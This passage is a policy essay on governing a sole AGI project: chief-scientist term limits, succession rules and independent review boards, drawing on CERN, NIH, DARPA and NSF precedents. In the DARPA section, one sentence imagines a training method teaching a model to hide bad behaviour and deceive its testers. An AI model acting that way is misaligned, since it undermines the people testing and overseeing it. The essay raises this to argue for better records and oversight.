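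They also had time. The vote to disband the executive committee came nine months after the cut, and the Commission signed the new agreement 17 months after the cut. The second phase began in April 2016. This delay was tolerable because an unfinished brain simulation endangered nobody. In nine months, an AGI project could use the disputed method to train a more capable model and deploy it, so reviewers would need the power to suspend a decision while they considered an appeal.

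## Setting a term limit

Removing Henry Markram from power in the Human Brain Project took nine months and a public revolt. With a term limit, a chief scientist would leave on schedule, without anyone first having to prove that the favoured approach had failed. This is an advantage in an entrenched project, where few people would have the resources to produce such proof. The drawback is that a good chief scientist would also have to leave when the term ended.

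### Four choices in the clause

A term should be long enough for a chief scientist to start a line of research and see results, and short enough to leave a successor time to change course. The upper limit depends on how long the project will last. At CERN, a permanent laboratory, the council of member states appoints the Director-General, usually for five years, according to CERN's *Director-General*.

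A fixed term limits a leader's tenure only if the charter also limits renewal. Institute directors at the US National Institutes of Health serve five-year terms, but the government can renew them indefinitely. Anthony Fauci led the infectious-disease institute for 38 years, according to Undark's *Do America’s Top Health Research Officials Stick Around Too Long?*. CERN also allows renewal, and Fabiola Gianotti led it for two terms, according to Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss*. Renewal lets a project keep someone who is doing well, but it also gives the chief scientist a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. If that person wanted fast progress, a chief scientist near the end of a first term might hesitate to report that the alignment method was failing. A single non-renewable term removes this incentive, but it also forces the project to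 replace good leaders after one term.

The chief scientist's superior is a poor judge of renewal if the two share a paradigm. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Vitality of the National Institutes of Health*, a 2003 report to Congress, offered a partial remedy. The head of NIH would recommend whether an institute director got a second term, but would have to consider the findings of an external review. A charter should also let the term lapse if nobody decides, because renewal by default would turn the limit into a formality.

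The last choice is whether the limit also applies to deputies. If only the chief scientist leaves, the people they promoted will still allocate computing power and assess staff. But if everyone leaves together, the project loses the people who remember which experiments failed and why. At CERN, the Director-General proposes the other directors to the council, and Thomson's *CERN management structure for 2026–2030, part 2* announced a team whose term matches the new Director-General's. Some heads of department, one level down, could stay. A directed AGI project could instead end the deputies' terms a few months after the chief scientist's, so that a successor could work with them before deciding whom to keep. It should also stop a departing chief scientist from becoming a deputy or an adviser with a budget.

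### What happened when leading scientists died

The best evidence on whether a leader's departure opens a field to other ideas comes from the deaths of prominent scientists. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) began with 12,935 elite academic life scientists in the United States, about 5 percent of the profession. Scientists qualified if they had exceptional grants, citations or patents, belonged to the national academies, or had won major awards for younger researchers. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

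The economists defined each scientist's fields using every paper from the last five years of the scientist's life on which he or she was the last author. In the life sciences, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. An algorithm in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, then used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other papers on the same subject. It ignored citations and co-authorship, so the scientist's social circle did not define the field. Each set of related papers counted as one subfield, which made the subfields very narrow. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 subfields, and the one built around a paper on yeast spores contained 72 related papers. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields in all.

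For comparison, the economists looked in the same journal and year for papers by stars who were still alive. They kept those with similar numbers of citations and authors and a last author within five years of the dead scientist's age. They then used the same algorithm to build 31,142 control subfields around these papers.

The analysis then compared the change in each subfield after the death with the change in its controls after the same date. In simplified form, the model sets the expected number of papers a year equal to exp(β₁ × after + β₂ × after × died + other terms). The other terms account for the subfield's age, the calendar year and permanent features of the subfield. β₂ is the effect of the death, equivalent to a percentage change of 100 × (exp(β₂) − 1).

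The economists report that papers by scientists who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 percent (β₂ = 0.082), while papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent. Total output rose by about 5 percent, but that estimate was imprecise. Both effects grew over time, and by the fifth year the extra papers from non-collaborators fully offset the collaborators' decline.

The extra papers were also unusually influential. The number of papers that ended up in the most cited 1 percent of their year rose by about 38 percent, while the number of rarely cited papers fell slightly. Most of the growth came from scientists new to the subfield, not from the star's established rivals. The newcomers took up its central questions but used newer ideas from other fields and tended not to build on the star's work. They seldom overturned the subfield's established beliefs.

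Some fields stayed closed to outsiders even after the star died. While the stars were alive, their reputation seems to have kept outsiders away more than any formal power did. Only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Entry by outsiders after a death was greatest where the star had been most eminent. But Azoulay and colleagues found less of it where researchers already agreed on questions and methods, or mostly wrote papers with one another. Outsiders also held back where the star's collaborators wrote many editorials or received much of the subfield's funding. There was no measurable increase in entry in subfields where an above-median number of those collaborators sat on grant panels. These are correlations, and several of the differences are not statistically significant, but they are consistent with one another and are the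 strongest argument for extending a term limit to deputies.

### Why a scheduled departure is different

Death removes a scientist completely and often without warning; 185 of the 452 scientists died suddenly. A chief scientist who reaches a term limit will probably still be famous, and can advise former deputies, speak to ministers and criticise a successor who changes course. If reputation deterred outsiders in the life sciences, a term limit would leave most of that deterrent in place.

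A known end date also gives the chief scientist time to prepare. Azoulay and colleagues worried that scientists who expected to die might practise "intellectual estate planning" by choosing close collaborators as the next leaders. Their main results held for both sudden and expected deaths, but a chief scientist would have more to pass on than a professor. In the last months of a term, the chief scientist could sign long contracts, promise computing power years ahead, or start a training run too expensive for anyone to abandon. A charter can prevent this by requiring outside approval for any commitment that extends far beyond the term. Knowing the date would also help rivals, who could have experiments ready for a new leader to consider.

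The outsiders in the study needed little permission to enter the field, because they already had posts and laboratories and could apply for grants from the same public funder. In a sole AGI project, researchers from another tradition would need someone to hire them and give them chips. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to succeed one another in fields that depend on expensive, specialised equipment. But a chief scientist would hold the formal powers that few of the star scientists who died had, so removing one could let in more outsiders than the study suggests. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

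The delay is discouraging in either case. If outsiders needed five years to replace the collaborators' lost output, a four-year project would end before they finished. A directed project could move people and computing power faster than academic careers allow, but only if the new leader wanted to.

The study also does not show that more turnover is always better. The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, because they moved from other subfields, and nobody measured what those subfields lost. The economists add that gatekeeping may help a young field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions, and alignment is a young field. Their working paper did not suggest term limits, but it cautiously favoured policies such as limits on funding per laboratory and awards that encourage older scientists to wind down their research. They dropped these suggestions from the 2019 journal version.

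### Two decades of failed limits at NIH

NIH has had ample opportunity to adopt term limits. The directors of its 27 institutes and centres shape whole fields, and many control more than $1 billion a year. In 2003 the National Academies recommended limiting these directors to two five-year terms and the head of NIH to two six-year terms. They argued that a research organisation needs regular turnover in its leadership to stay vigorous, and that NIH's reviews of its directors were too informal to be effective.

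Nobody adopted either limit. The NIH Council of Public Representatives' *COPR Response to the NRC/IOM Report* (2004) commented on nine of the 14 recommendations but not on these two, and said its silence meant neither acceptance nor rejection. Robert Cook-Deegan, who has written on the agency's history, told Undark that NIH's leaders probably disliked the idea and let it "dangle". Long tenures had become more common by then. Three of the 17 directors who started in the 1960s served more than ten years, compared with seven of the 16 who started in the 1990s. One of those seven, Richard Hodes of the ageing institute, will retire on 7 December 2026 after 33 years, according to Newsroom America's *NIH Aging Institute Director Dr. Richard J. Hodes to Retire* (2026).

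A more modest attempt also failed. In 2019 NIH announced a 12-year limit for the 272 chiefs of its own laboratories and branches, 71 of whom had held their posts for more than two decades. NIH aimed to bring in more women and people from minorities, not new scientific ideas. Grens reported in *NIH Imposes Term Limits for Lab Chiefs* that the policy would start the following year, with exceptions where a change would have "serious consequences". It had not started by September 2025, according to Nina Schor, who had run the agency's in-house research until that year.

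Since the pandemic, term limits have become a Republican cause. Some House Republicans proposed a limit of two five-year terms in 2024, and the Paragon Institute's *Fixing the Engine of American Science* (2025) also recommended limits for institute directors. Early in 2026 an unnamed senior official told Undark that the health department was discussing them. But in May NIH's current head, Jay Bhattacharya, said he no longer favoured them, although he still thought turnover and a mix of experience were healthy. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reported the remark in *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026).

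NIH's experience shows how hard term limits are to introduce once people hold the posts, not that they work badly, since NIH never tried them. The senior staff who would have had to carry out the 2019 policy worked alongside the people it would have removed. Founders of an AGI project have an easier task because they can write the limit before they appoint anyone. They should also make it hard to amend. Undark suggests that the health department could probably impose term limits by itself, but that making them last might take an act of Congress. An exception as loose as one for "serious consequences" would be especially dangerous in an AGI project, where almost any change of leader could qualify.

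Former directors disagree about term limits less than the history suggests. Story Landis, who led the neurology institute from 2003 to 2014, at first saw no reason to remove a successful director after five years "just to get rid of them". Landis preferred rigorous reviews, but later wrote to Undark in favour of a ten-year maximum. Walter Koroshetz, who succeeded Landis, thought 10 to 15 years might be ideal. Koroshetz also pointed out that staff below the director often stay for two decades or more, and may base their view of science on what they learned before they arrived. A new director can push them to try something different.

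Cook-Deegan gave an example of what can go wrong without a term limit. Claude Lenfant led the heart, lung and blood institute from 1982 to 2003. Under him it did very little to support research on tobacco control, although smoking kills more people through heart and lung disease than through cancer. The cancer institute did much more. This is one critic's reading of one director, but it also shows the value of a second funder, which a sole AGI project would lack.

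The case for long tenure rests mostly on how much a director has to learn. A former NIH associate director for science policy wrote in The Scientist that long-serving leaders were often the biggest obstacles to change, but that their objections improved the final policies because they remembered earlier mistakes and knew how researchers would react. The writer, who saw ten changes of director over nearly a decade, thought the necessary expertise could take years to acquire. A chief scientist in a four-year project would not have that long, so it is more important that deputies and written records preserve some of that knowledge.

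### Turnover as a tool of political control

NIH has had high turnover among its institute directors since 2025, without any term limit. That spring, the Trump administration dismissed five directors or put them on leave, and all five later lost their posts. By January 2026, 15 institutes and centres had vacant directorships, according to Undark's *At NIH, a Power Struggle Over Institute Directorships Deepens*. NIH had traditionally used search committees that included outside scientists, but several people close to the agency said it had not formed them for the latest appointments. A close friend of the vice president became head of the environmental health institute without any apparent search.

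Koroshetz's departure shows how a renewable term can help a government that wants control. Bhattacharya told staff that Koroshetz's performance had been "exceptional", but that the health department had chosen a change of leadership. The department has the final say over these appointments. In 2003 the National Academies proposed moving that authority to the head of NIH. If Congress had done so, Bhattacharya could have kept Koroshetz. But the protection would have been weak, because a president also appoints the head of NIH.

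Supporters of political control have a reasonable argument. Mike Lauer, who ran NIH's external grants until early 2025, told Undark that politicians see it as a way to make an agency more transparent and more responsive to voters. He thought these benefits could be significant, but listed short-term thinking, unstable budgets and lost expertise among the drawbacks. In June 2026, NIH employees who had protested a year earlier said that political influence had taken hold at the agency (Newhouse, *A year after sounding the alarm*, 2026).

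The administration removed people without using term limits, so these events are not evidence against the limits themselves. But limits would give a government more vacancies to fill. If NIH had a strict ten-year maximum and its directors' starting dates were evenly spread, about 11 of the 27 posts would reach the limit during each four-year presidency. The AGI project would have only one such post, but a government that disliked the chief scientist's warnings could wait for the term to end, which would attract less attention than a dismissal.

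A charter can reduce the danger by guaranteeing the chief scientist's term as well as limiting it. Governments could then dismiss the chief scientist early only for stated reasons, such as misconduct or a serious breach of safety rules, and only by the same majority that made the appointment. They would still decide how much risk to accept, but could not dismiss the chief scientist to settle a choice between two interpretability methods. However, the guarantee also protects a stubborn chief scientist who breaks no rule. Choosing a successor needs its own safeguards, or each scheduled departure becomes an opportunity to install a loyalist.

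### How long a term should be in a short project

Most of the term limits under discussion at NIH would have no effect in a four-year project, because even a single five-year term would outlast it. For a project of D months and terms of L months, the number of handovers is D ÷ L, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. The table uses this formula for a 48-month project, assuming that each handover disrupts three months.

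| Length of term | Handovers | Months disrupted | Share of project | Time under the last leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0% | 48 months |
| 2 years | 1 | 3 | 6% | 24 months |
| 18 months | 2 | 6 | 12.5% | 12 months |
| 1 year | 3 | 9 | 19% | 12 months |

The last column matters because the final leader faces no further scheduled change. With two-year terms, if the favoured approach began to fail in month 25, the limit would not force a change of leader in the remaining two years. Using 18-month terms shortens this unprotected period to one year but adds three months of disruption. One-year terms would not shorten it further, and would leave each leader about nine undisturbed months to work. Even DARPA, which depends on rapid turnover, appoints people for two years at a time.

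Three months is only an assumption. Teams could continue with approved experiments during a handover, but decisions about new directions would probably wait. CERN prepares its handovers thoroughly. In November 2024 it announced that Mark Thomson would take over as Director-General in January 2026, almost 14 months later, and by June 2025 its council had approved his directors. The same lead time would take up 29 percent of a four-year project, and with 18-month terms the project would have to choose each successor about four months after the current leader started. Two or three months of overlap would be more realistic.

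An unplanned handover can take much longer. NIH announced a new director for Fauci's former institute in November 2026 (*Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director*, 2026), about a year and a half after the administration had pushed out the previous one. If each handover disrupted six months instead of three, a project with 18-month terms would lose a quarter of its time.

A term could also end at a bad moment. Thomson left the departments that run CERN's accelerators as they were, because a major reorganisation might have delayed work during the collider's coming long shutdown. An AGI project would have a similar reason not to change leaders in the middle of a large training run. A charter could let an outside body postpone a handover once, for no more than three months. It should not tie the end of a term to the end of a training run, because the chief scientist would largely control when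 the run ended.

The larger uncertainty is how long the project will last. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If a directed project started in January 2027 and they were right, even a one-year term would expire too late. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If the project ran until January 2040, a total of 156 months, five-year terms would give two handovers, while 18-month terms would give eight and disrupt two years of work.

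One clause could set a first term of two years, with one possible extension of three, for both the four-year and the thirteen-year project. The four-year project would decide halfway through whether to keep its leader, and no chief scientist in the longer project could serve more than five years. The thirteen-year project would have between two and six handovers, depending on how many leaders won an extension. The chief scientist would still have a reason to please whoever grants the extension, so that body should include experts from outside the project and consider whether the leader gave rival approaches a fair test. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, this decision would come after the most important choices about alignment, so the project would have to depend on checks that work during a term.

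## Rotating the leadership and choosing successors

A term limit determines when a chief scientist leaves, but not who takes over. Promoting from within tends to preserve the outgoing leader's paradigm, and the people making the appointment will usually want that leader's opinion of each candidate. Founders who want to keep a change of paradigm possible therefore need rules for choosing the successor as well as a term limit.

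### Elections at CERN

Frequent elections do not solve this problem by themselves, as the four main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider show. Each is a collaboration of universities and institutes that elects a spokesperson to lead it. *The CMS Constitution* (2015), which governs one of the four, the CMS experiment, makes the spokesperson responsible for its scientific and technical direction, within policies that the member institutions agree on.

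In CMS, each member institution casts one secret vote for spokesperson. If no candidate gets at least half the votes, the top two go to a runoff the same day. If only one person stands, the institutions still vote for or against, and an abstention counts as a vote against. The election normally takes place at least six months before the handover, and the winner attends management meetings in the meantime. A two-thirds majority can remove a spokesperson early.

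Spokespersons of the large CERN experiments serve short terms. The 2015 CMS constitution gives its spokesperson a two-year term without re-election. ATLAS, which has more than 5,500 members, also elects its spokesperson for two years but allows a second term, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *The Collaboration*. ALICE and LHCb elect theirs for three years, according to CERN's *ALICE welcomes its new management* and the University of Warwick's *Warwick professor appointed LHCb spokesperson*.

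Yet in three of the four experiments, the current spokesperson was a deputy in the previous team. Stéphane Willocq was Andreas Hoecker's deputy at ATLAS before succeeding him in March 2025. Hoecker had also served two terms as deputy before his two as spokesperson, according to the ATLAS Collaboration's *Steering ATLAS forward with new management* (2025). Kai Schweda was a deputy at ALICE for three years before becoming spokesperson, and the CMS Collaboration also chose a deputy, Anadi Canepa. The exception is LHCb, whose spokesperson, Timothy Gershon, was not in the outgoing team listed in CERN's *Timothy Gershon and Paula Collins are LHCb’s new spokesperson and deputy spokesperson*.

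The deputies may have been the best candidates, and continuity is valuable because a detector's purpose changes little between elections, so this pattern is not evidence of entrenchment. But a directed AGI project might need to change direction, and its voters could also prefer people who had already done part of the job. A charter could bar a chief scientist's deputies from succeeding directly. At CERN that rule would have excluded three of the four current spokespersons, which gives some idea of how much experience a project could lose.

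### Four ways to choose a successor

The governing board could appoint the chief scientist, as CERN's council appoints its Director-General. The governments that pay for the project would then also choose its leader, so it would be clear who is responsible, and they could bring in an outsider whom the staff would never elect. However, political representatives would struggle to judge between an interpretability researcher and a specialist in scalable oversight. They would probably ask the outgoing chief scientist, the expert they know best, or prefer someone loyal to them.

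A search committee of outside scientists would reduce both risks if it had to nominate at least two candidates from different research traditions. The charter should make the committee compulsory, since at NIH it was only a custom and the government could ignore it. The outgoing leader could answer the committee's questions but should not rank the candidates. AGATA, a smaller physics collaboration, similarly excludes its spokesperson from any vote about the role.

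**Election by the project's scientists.** Scientists understand the work and know which colleagues listen to contrary evidence. But if a chief scientist has recruited 70 of the project's 100 researchers from one tradition, those 70 can elect that tradition's candidate every time. CMS is less exposed to this because its voters represent institutions that employ their own scientists. An AGI project could give each research team one vote, but a chief scientist with the power to create teams could use it to add votes. It would be worth copying CMS's rule that a new institution cannot vote until it has been a member for a year.

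Elections also need people willing to stand. When DRD6, a collaboration based at CERN, sought a spokesperson in 2024, its search committee received 12 messages nominating five people, only one of whom agreed to run (Auffray, Laktineh and Pleier, *DRD6 Spokesperson Election*, 2024). Few people can lead frontier AI research, and in a sole project most of them would already work for the outgoing leader. This shortage affects every method of succession. To enlarge the pool, the project could give the heads of minority teams experience running large training efforts well before a vacancy.

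The charter could rotate the chief scientist's post among research traditions on a schedule, for example from a specialist in feedback training to an interpretability researcher and then to someone from AI control. Only this method guarantees a minority tradition a turn. It also gives each leader a reason to treat the next tradition's researchers fairly, because one of them will soon be in charge.

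The traditions would be hard to define. A list drawn up at the start would omit any agenda invented later, and an ambitious candidate could adopt whichever label was due next. The schedule might also require a leader whose approach the evidence had already discredited. CMS does alternate the representatives of certain groups of countries on its management board. A new representative cannot come from a country that has held the seat in the past four years. This works because nobody disputes which country an institute is in. A charter could use a rule that is equally easy to check, such as barring two successive chief scientists from the same research team.

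The project could have two co-directors from rival research traditions. A minority agenda would then have an advocate present whenever the leadership made a decision, without waiting years for its turn. The Pierre Auger Collaboration (2016), a physics group, elects both a spokesperson and a co-spokesperson. CFG would allow two directors of research in its European institution, though to share a demanding job rather than to represent rival views.

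But two directors can deadlock, and then whoever breaks the tie holds the chief scientist's authority. They could also avoid conflict by leaving each other's budgets alone, while a third agenda got no funding. Governments would find it harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision.

One level below its spokesperson, CMS normally appoints two coordinators for each area of work, with two-year terms that start a year apart. An AGI project could adapt this by giving one chief scientist the final say and adding a deputy from a different tradition, whose term would start halfway through the chief scientist's. The governing board would appoint this deputy, so any rule against deputies succeeding the chief scientist should apply only to deputies the chief scientist chose.

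Appointing the successor from an outside committee's shortlist, and having such a deputy, seems best for a project that needs quick decisions. It keeps one person responsible and gives the outgoing leader the least influence over the choice. This judgement is based on incentives, because none of these precedents provides a comparison of succession methods.

### What DARPA's rotation can and cannot show

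Rotation can extend well below the top post. At DARPA, scientific leaders generally serve at most three two-year terms, according to Undark. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, programme managers, who devise and run the agency's research programmes, serve two years, with a possible extension to four.

In an account of its own methods, DARPA (2016) called "short tenure and continual rotation" probably the most important contributors to its continuing innovation. Programme managers, office directors and their deputies made up most of its employees and generally stayed for four or five years. Their identity badges showed their leaving dates. One office director estimated annual turnover at 25 percent. New managers brought new ideas and had no loyalty to the programmes they inherited, so they felt free to change or cut them.

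This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the agency's own staff, who don't compare DARPA with a similar agency that did not rotate its managers. The same document also credits DARPA's sense of mission, the autonomy of its managers and its tolerance of failure. DARPA pays outside contractors to do the research, so managers can leave while the research teams stay together. It also runs many programmes at once, so it can survive a bad appointment more easily. Stefanie Tompkins, then an office director, said that about 30 percent of new hires were "amazing" but that nobody could tell in advance which ones. An AGI project would have only one chief scientist at a time, and replacing an excellent one would risk appointing someone worse.

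The usual objection to rotation is that an organisation loses what its staff have learned. DARPA replied that some of what people remember is wrong or out of date. Long-serving staff may cite an old failure as proof that something is impossible, even though new tools have made it feasible. DARPA's example was stealth aircraft, which became practical partly because computers could stabilise shapes that had been too difficult to fly.

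That reply is less convincing for alignment. Everyone can see when an aircraft design fails again, but a training method that once taught a model to hide bad behaviour might look like a success the second time, unless someone remembered how the first model had deceived its testers. An AGI project should therefore keep written records and also require departing leaders to answer questions about failed experiments. DARPA also draws on what its former staff remember. Its *Alumni Outreach* calls them a "living repository" of the agency's history and describes events where they share lessons with current staff.

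Leaders with short terms may also neglect work that takes longer than they have. DARPA's programmes last only three to five years, but promising results can lead to a follow-on programme. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* describes this arrangement as "multigenerational". However, each new manager can choose not to continue the work. A new chief scientist who is free to end an entrenched programme can also close a minority one just before it produces results. A charter could let approved programmes continue to their next milestone after a handover, unless the new leader gave an outside body a good reason to stop them sooner.

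Term limits on each post do not stop the same people from moving between posts. Stefanie Tompkins became DARPA's director after 11 years in other roles at the agency, including programme manager, deputy office director and chief of staff (ExecutiveGov, *DARPA Vet Stefanie Tompkins Takes Up Role as Agency’s Director*). That experience was probably useful, but founders who want to limit one person's influence should cap total years in senior posts as well as years in each.

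### The National Science Foundation's rotators

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has long brought in outside scientists to help run it. Most of these "rotators" stay on their universities' payrolls, and NSF reimburses most of the cost. They serve for up to two years, extendable to four, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors. From 2008 to 2017, rotators averaged about 12 percent of the workforce but 17 percent of staff costs, partly because the federal salary cap did not apply to them. In 2012, NSF spent about $6.7 million more on them than permanent employees would have cost.

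NSF largely solved the problem of what rotators cost. From 2017 it required universities to pay 10 percent of a new rotator's salary and benefits, unless it granted a waiver. *Rotator Study* (Freyman 2022), an internal NSF evaluation, found that by 2019 rotators cost less than comparable employees, although the comparison left out daily allowances and research travel. An AGI project would probably find it harder to keep costs down, because it would have to match what AI companies pay.

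Conflicts of interest are harder to remove, because rotators return to universities that compete for NSF's grants. Undark lists these conflicts among the problems that the NSF Office of Inspector General (2015) raised in its testimony to Congress about the management of rotators. A chief scientist on loan from an AI company would have a similar conflict if the company had patents or products based on one alignment method. The project could require the chief scientist to resign from the company and sell any shares, but fewer people would accept the post.

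Rotation can also shift power to the staff who remain. An earlier audit by the NSF Office of Inspector General found that rotating executives generally lacked a working knowledge of the federal government's culture and management processes. NSF also left them out of its system for managing performance. Such executives have to rely on permanent deputies, who can shape decisions by what they present as feasible. In an AGI project, the people who schedule the computing clusters could have similar influence. So could the AI systems that did much of the research, if an earlier leader's priorities had shaped their training. A new chief scientist would need a few staff of their own and direct access to the records of who gets computing power.

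At the National Science Foundation (NSF) in October 2024, temporary staff known as rotators held six of the eight assistant director posts, which then ran the main research divisions, and 18 of the 36 posts one level down. By May 2026, permanent staff held all seven of the new top posts that were occupied, and all seven had previously been deputy assistant directors (Zhang, *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*, 2026). NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) had announced a cut in temporary staff from 368 to a target of 70.

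NSF made these changes after federal guidance from 2022 said that rotators, who are not government employees, could not supervise those who are, and not because rotation had produced bad science. Ambrose (2016) reported in *NSF Reviewing Use of Rotating Scientists, May Seek New Hiring Authorities* that NSF had already considered relying less on rotators for executive posts. But politics played a part in who stayed. NSF's chief management officer said that the leadership had looked for skills that would support the administration's priorities, and had let other temporary appointments lapse. Short appointments made this easy, because NSF could remove people by not renewing them.

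Little is known about whether rotators changed what NSF funded. GAO found in 2018 that the agency had not fully evaluated their contribution, partly because they worked alongside permanent staff and were hard to assess separately. NSF responded with Freyman's study, which measured rotators' home states, institutions, ethnicity and cost, but not whether they chose different research. *The value of insiders as mentors*, by Hoenen and Kolympiris, found a measurable benefit at universities, for early-career researchers who had a colleague with NSF experience.

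Jim Olds, who ran NSF's biology division from 2014 to 2018, told Undark that the rotation system had worked well overall and that long tenures had made NIH more averse to risk. The evidence that rotating managers changes the direction of research is mainly testimony like this from people inside the agencies. Azoulay and colleagues' study of scientists' deaths has much better data, but it covers eminent researchers rather than managers.

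### Staggered terms and self-chosen successors

Whichever method a charter uses, some board or committee will help choose the successor, and anyone who controls that body can control the choice. Staggered terms make this harder by replacing only some of its members at a time. The International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, gives its board members four-year terms and replaces half of them every two years. To set up this rotation, some of the first members must serve shorter terms than others. Under the Council's *Call for nominations ISC Governing Board 2024* (2024), the president and half of the other members kept their seats until October 2026, and the remaining seats came up for renewal in 2024.

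In a four-year AGI project, the same terms would allow only one partial replacement before the project ended. A search committee of eight could instead have two-year terms, with four seats changing each year. A government that gained control of appointments would fill half the seats at the first replacement and could not have a majority until the second, one to two years after taking control. The delay would also slow a government trying to reform an already biased committee.

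Staggered terms do not protect a board from mass dismissal. In April 2026 the White House fired every member of NSF's governing board, according to Zhang. A charter should therefore allow members to be removed only one at a time and for stated reasons, with appeals heard by an independent body.

To preserve knowledge, CFG would stagger the terms of its Mission Alignment Board and let members propose their own successors, subject to the member states' approval. CFG does not specify whether each departing member or a majority of the board would choose the nominee. Suppose that six of nine members favour feedback training and three favour interpretability. If each departing member proposes someone like-minded, the board stays divided six to three, whatever the evidence shows. If a majority chooses every nominee, supporters of feedback training could replace all three members who favour interpretability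 within one full cycle of terms.

The member states' approval is a weak safeguard. The states could reject a nominee, but the same people would propose the next one, and the states' political representatives might not notice that every candidate shared the same scientific assumptions. Staggered appointments make the problem harder to see, because no single round changes the board much.

CFG has a better rule for its other advisory board, which oversees how the institution scales up and releases its models. Member states could appoint that board's members directly, in staggered rounds. However, this gives governments more influence, which self-selection guards against. As a compromise, current members could identify the expertise the board lacks, scientific academies in several countries could nominate candidates, and the member states could choose among them.

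## Setting up an independent scientific review board

An independent review board can judge the research direction during a chief scientist's term, while there is still time to change it. But a board can also achieve little, as the Human Brain Project's advisory boards did while the project's leader sat on all of them. The board's charter has to specify who appoints the members, which conflicts of interest disqualify them, what they may see, how often they meet, what triggers a review and whether the board's findings are binding.

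### Judging models and judging the portfolio

Proposals often give one board two jobs. In a safety review, members decide whether a particular model is safe enough to train further or to use. In a portfolio review, they decide whether the project is pursuing too few approaches to alignment.

A safety review starts when someone asks for permission to do something. Hastings-Woodhouse would require the technical teams to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, at several checkpoints, including the start of a large training run, the first use of the model inside the project and any expansion of the model's access to other systems. A portfolio review needs a different trigger, because nobody has to ask for permission to leave a research agenda unstaffed. It also needs different evidence, because the board members must compare existing teams with teams that the project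 never created.

One board could do both jobs, but urgent decisions about models would tend to take time away from the slower question. Its members might also become attached to a method. For example, after approving several models because of their feedback training, they would find it awkward to conclude that the project relied on it too much. CFG divides the jobs between its two advisory boards, and the one that handles releases also audits whether staff follow the safety framework.

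Safety reviewers can still influence the research. If they rejected every safety case that rested only on behavioural tests, the leadership would have to fund another source of evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a thorough understanding of a model's internals and a mathematical proof of safety as two such sources. But this pressure would help only research that can produce evidence about the next model. Research that might produce results in five years would need a portfolio board to defend it.

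### Who appoints the members

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the appointment procedure of two US nuclear bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates civilian reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Each has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. By law, the safety board's members must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. Under such a procedure, a chief scientist would have no formal say in who reviews the project.

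However, a government can disable such a board by leaving its seats empty. The safety board needs three members for a quorum, and it had only two after its chair retired in January 2025. Another member's term ended that October. In most cases, a 2020 law prevents members from staying on after their terms end, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). In November, the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the Senate had received no formal nominations. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. By July 2026 it had one member left, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*.

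A charter can guard against vacancies by letting members serve until their successors arrive. It could also let scientific academies fill any seat that governments leave empty for three months, and forbid new frontier training runs while the board lacks a quorum. Governments eager to start a training run would then have a reason to fill the seats, though they might choose people who would approve everything.

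The members should come from several research traditions, or they may share the chief scientist's blind spots. But rivalry among members can paralyse the board. Assessments that GAO reviewed attributed the safety board's low point in 2018 mainly to divisions among its members, which damaged staff morale and led outsiders to doubt that the board could do its job. The members later relied less on written votes and more on private discussion. An AGI project's board would probably need the same freedom to argue in private, as long as it published its conclusions or at least gave them to the funders.

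### Conflicts of interest and the Zinder committee

Outside experts are not independent if they depend on the project for funding. The US National Cancer Institute had this problem with its Special Virus Cancer Program, which looked for viruses that cause human cancer. The programme paid for outside research through contracts that its own staff managed, rather than ordinary grants. In 1973, after growing criticism from scientists, the National Cancer Advisory Board asked a nine-member committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder to review the programme.

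*Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (The Cancer Letter, March 1974) describes the committee's findings. The scientists who reviewed the programme's contracts generally held generous contracts of their own, and new reviewers tended to become contractors. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the committee that reviewed their own work. Renewal was almost automatic, which the committee thought partly explained the poor quality of some of the research. In one year the programme distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while the institute spent $7 million on about 100 other virology grants. The committee concluded that a single funding channel run this way should not control so much of the field's money.

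The programme's leaders disputed much of this in a reply that the Cancer History Project (1974) reproduces. They said that 14 reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot, that every contract went through two or three review groups, and that government employees did not dominate those groups. They also pointed out that the National Institutes of Health spent $58 million on 1,090 cancer-related grants. Rejected researchers did have other funders, but a sole AGI project could not offer that defence. The voting rules also left the main objection unanswered, because secret ballots protect reviewers from pressure but do not remove the interest they share if most of them hold contracts from the same programme.

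The advisory board adopted the committee's recommendations as policy and appointed four of its members to monitor them. By July 1975, two new committees, with no members from the institute, were ranking the contract applications. The programme also had its first advisory committee on broad research direction, according to The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due in Three-Four Years; Virus Research Opportunities Described*. John Moloney, who still ran the programme, said that opening its calls to more scientists had increased competition. He doubted there had been any cronyism.

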